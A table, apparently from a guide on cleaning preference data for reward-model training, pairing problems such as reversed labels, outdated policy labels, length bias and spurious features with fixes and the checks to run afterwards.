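| Labels confirmed as reversed | Flip them | Blind relabelling of a sample, then new answers to the same prompts |
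| Labels from an old content policy | Relabel, or state the policy in the prompt | Requests that the old and new policies treat differently |
| A feature wins too often between equally good answers | Balance it within groups of equal quality | Whether new answers now avoid the feature |
| A bias spread thinly over many pairs | Reweight the pairs | Results by subject, including harmless requests that sound dangerous |
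| Raters overvalue length | Add ties or length rewrites | Prompts that need long answers, and stated confidence and sycophancy |
| Several known spurious features | Add ties that vary them all, and retrain from the start if there are many ties | Margins on held-out ties, and features that the ties did not vary |
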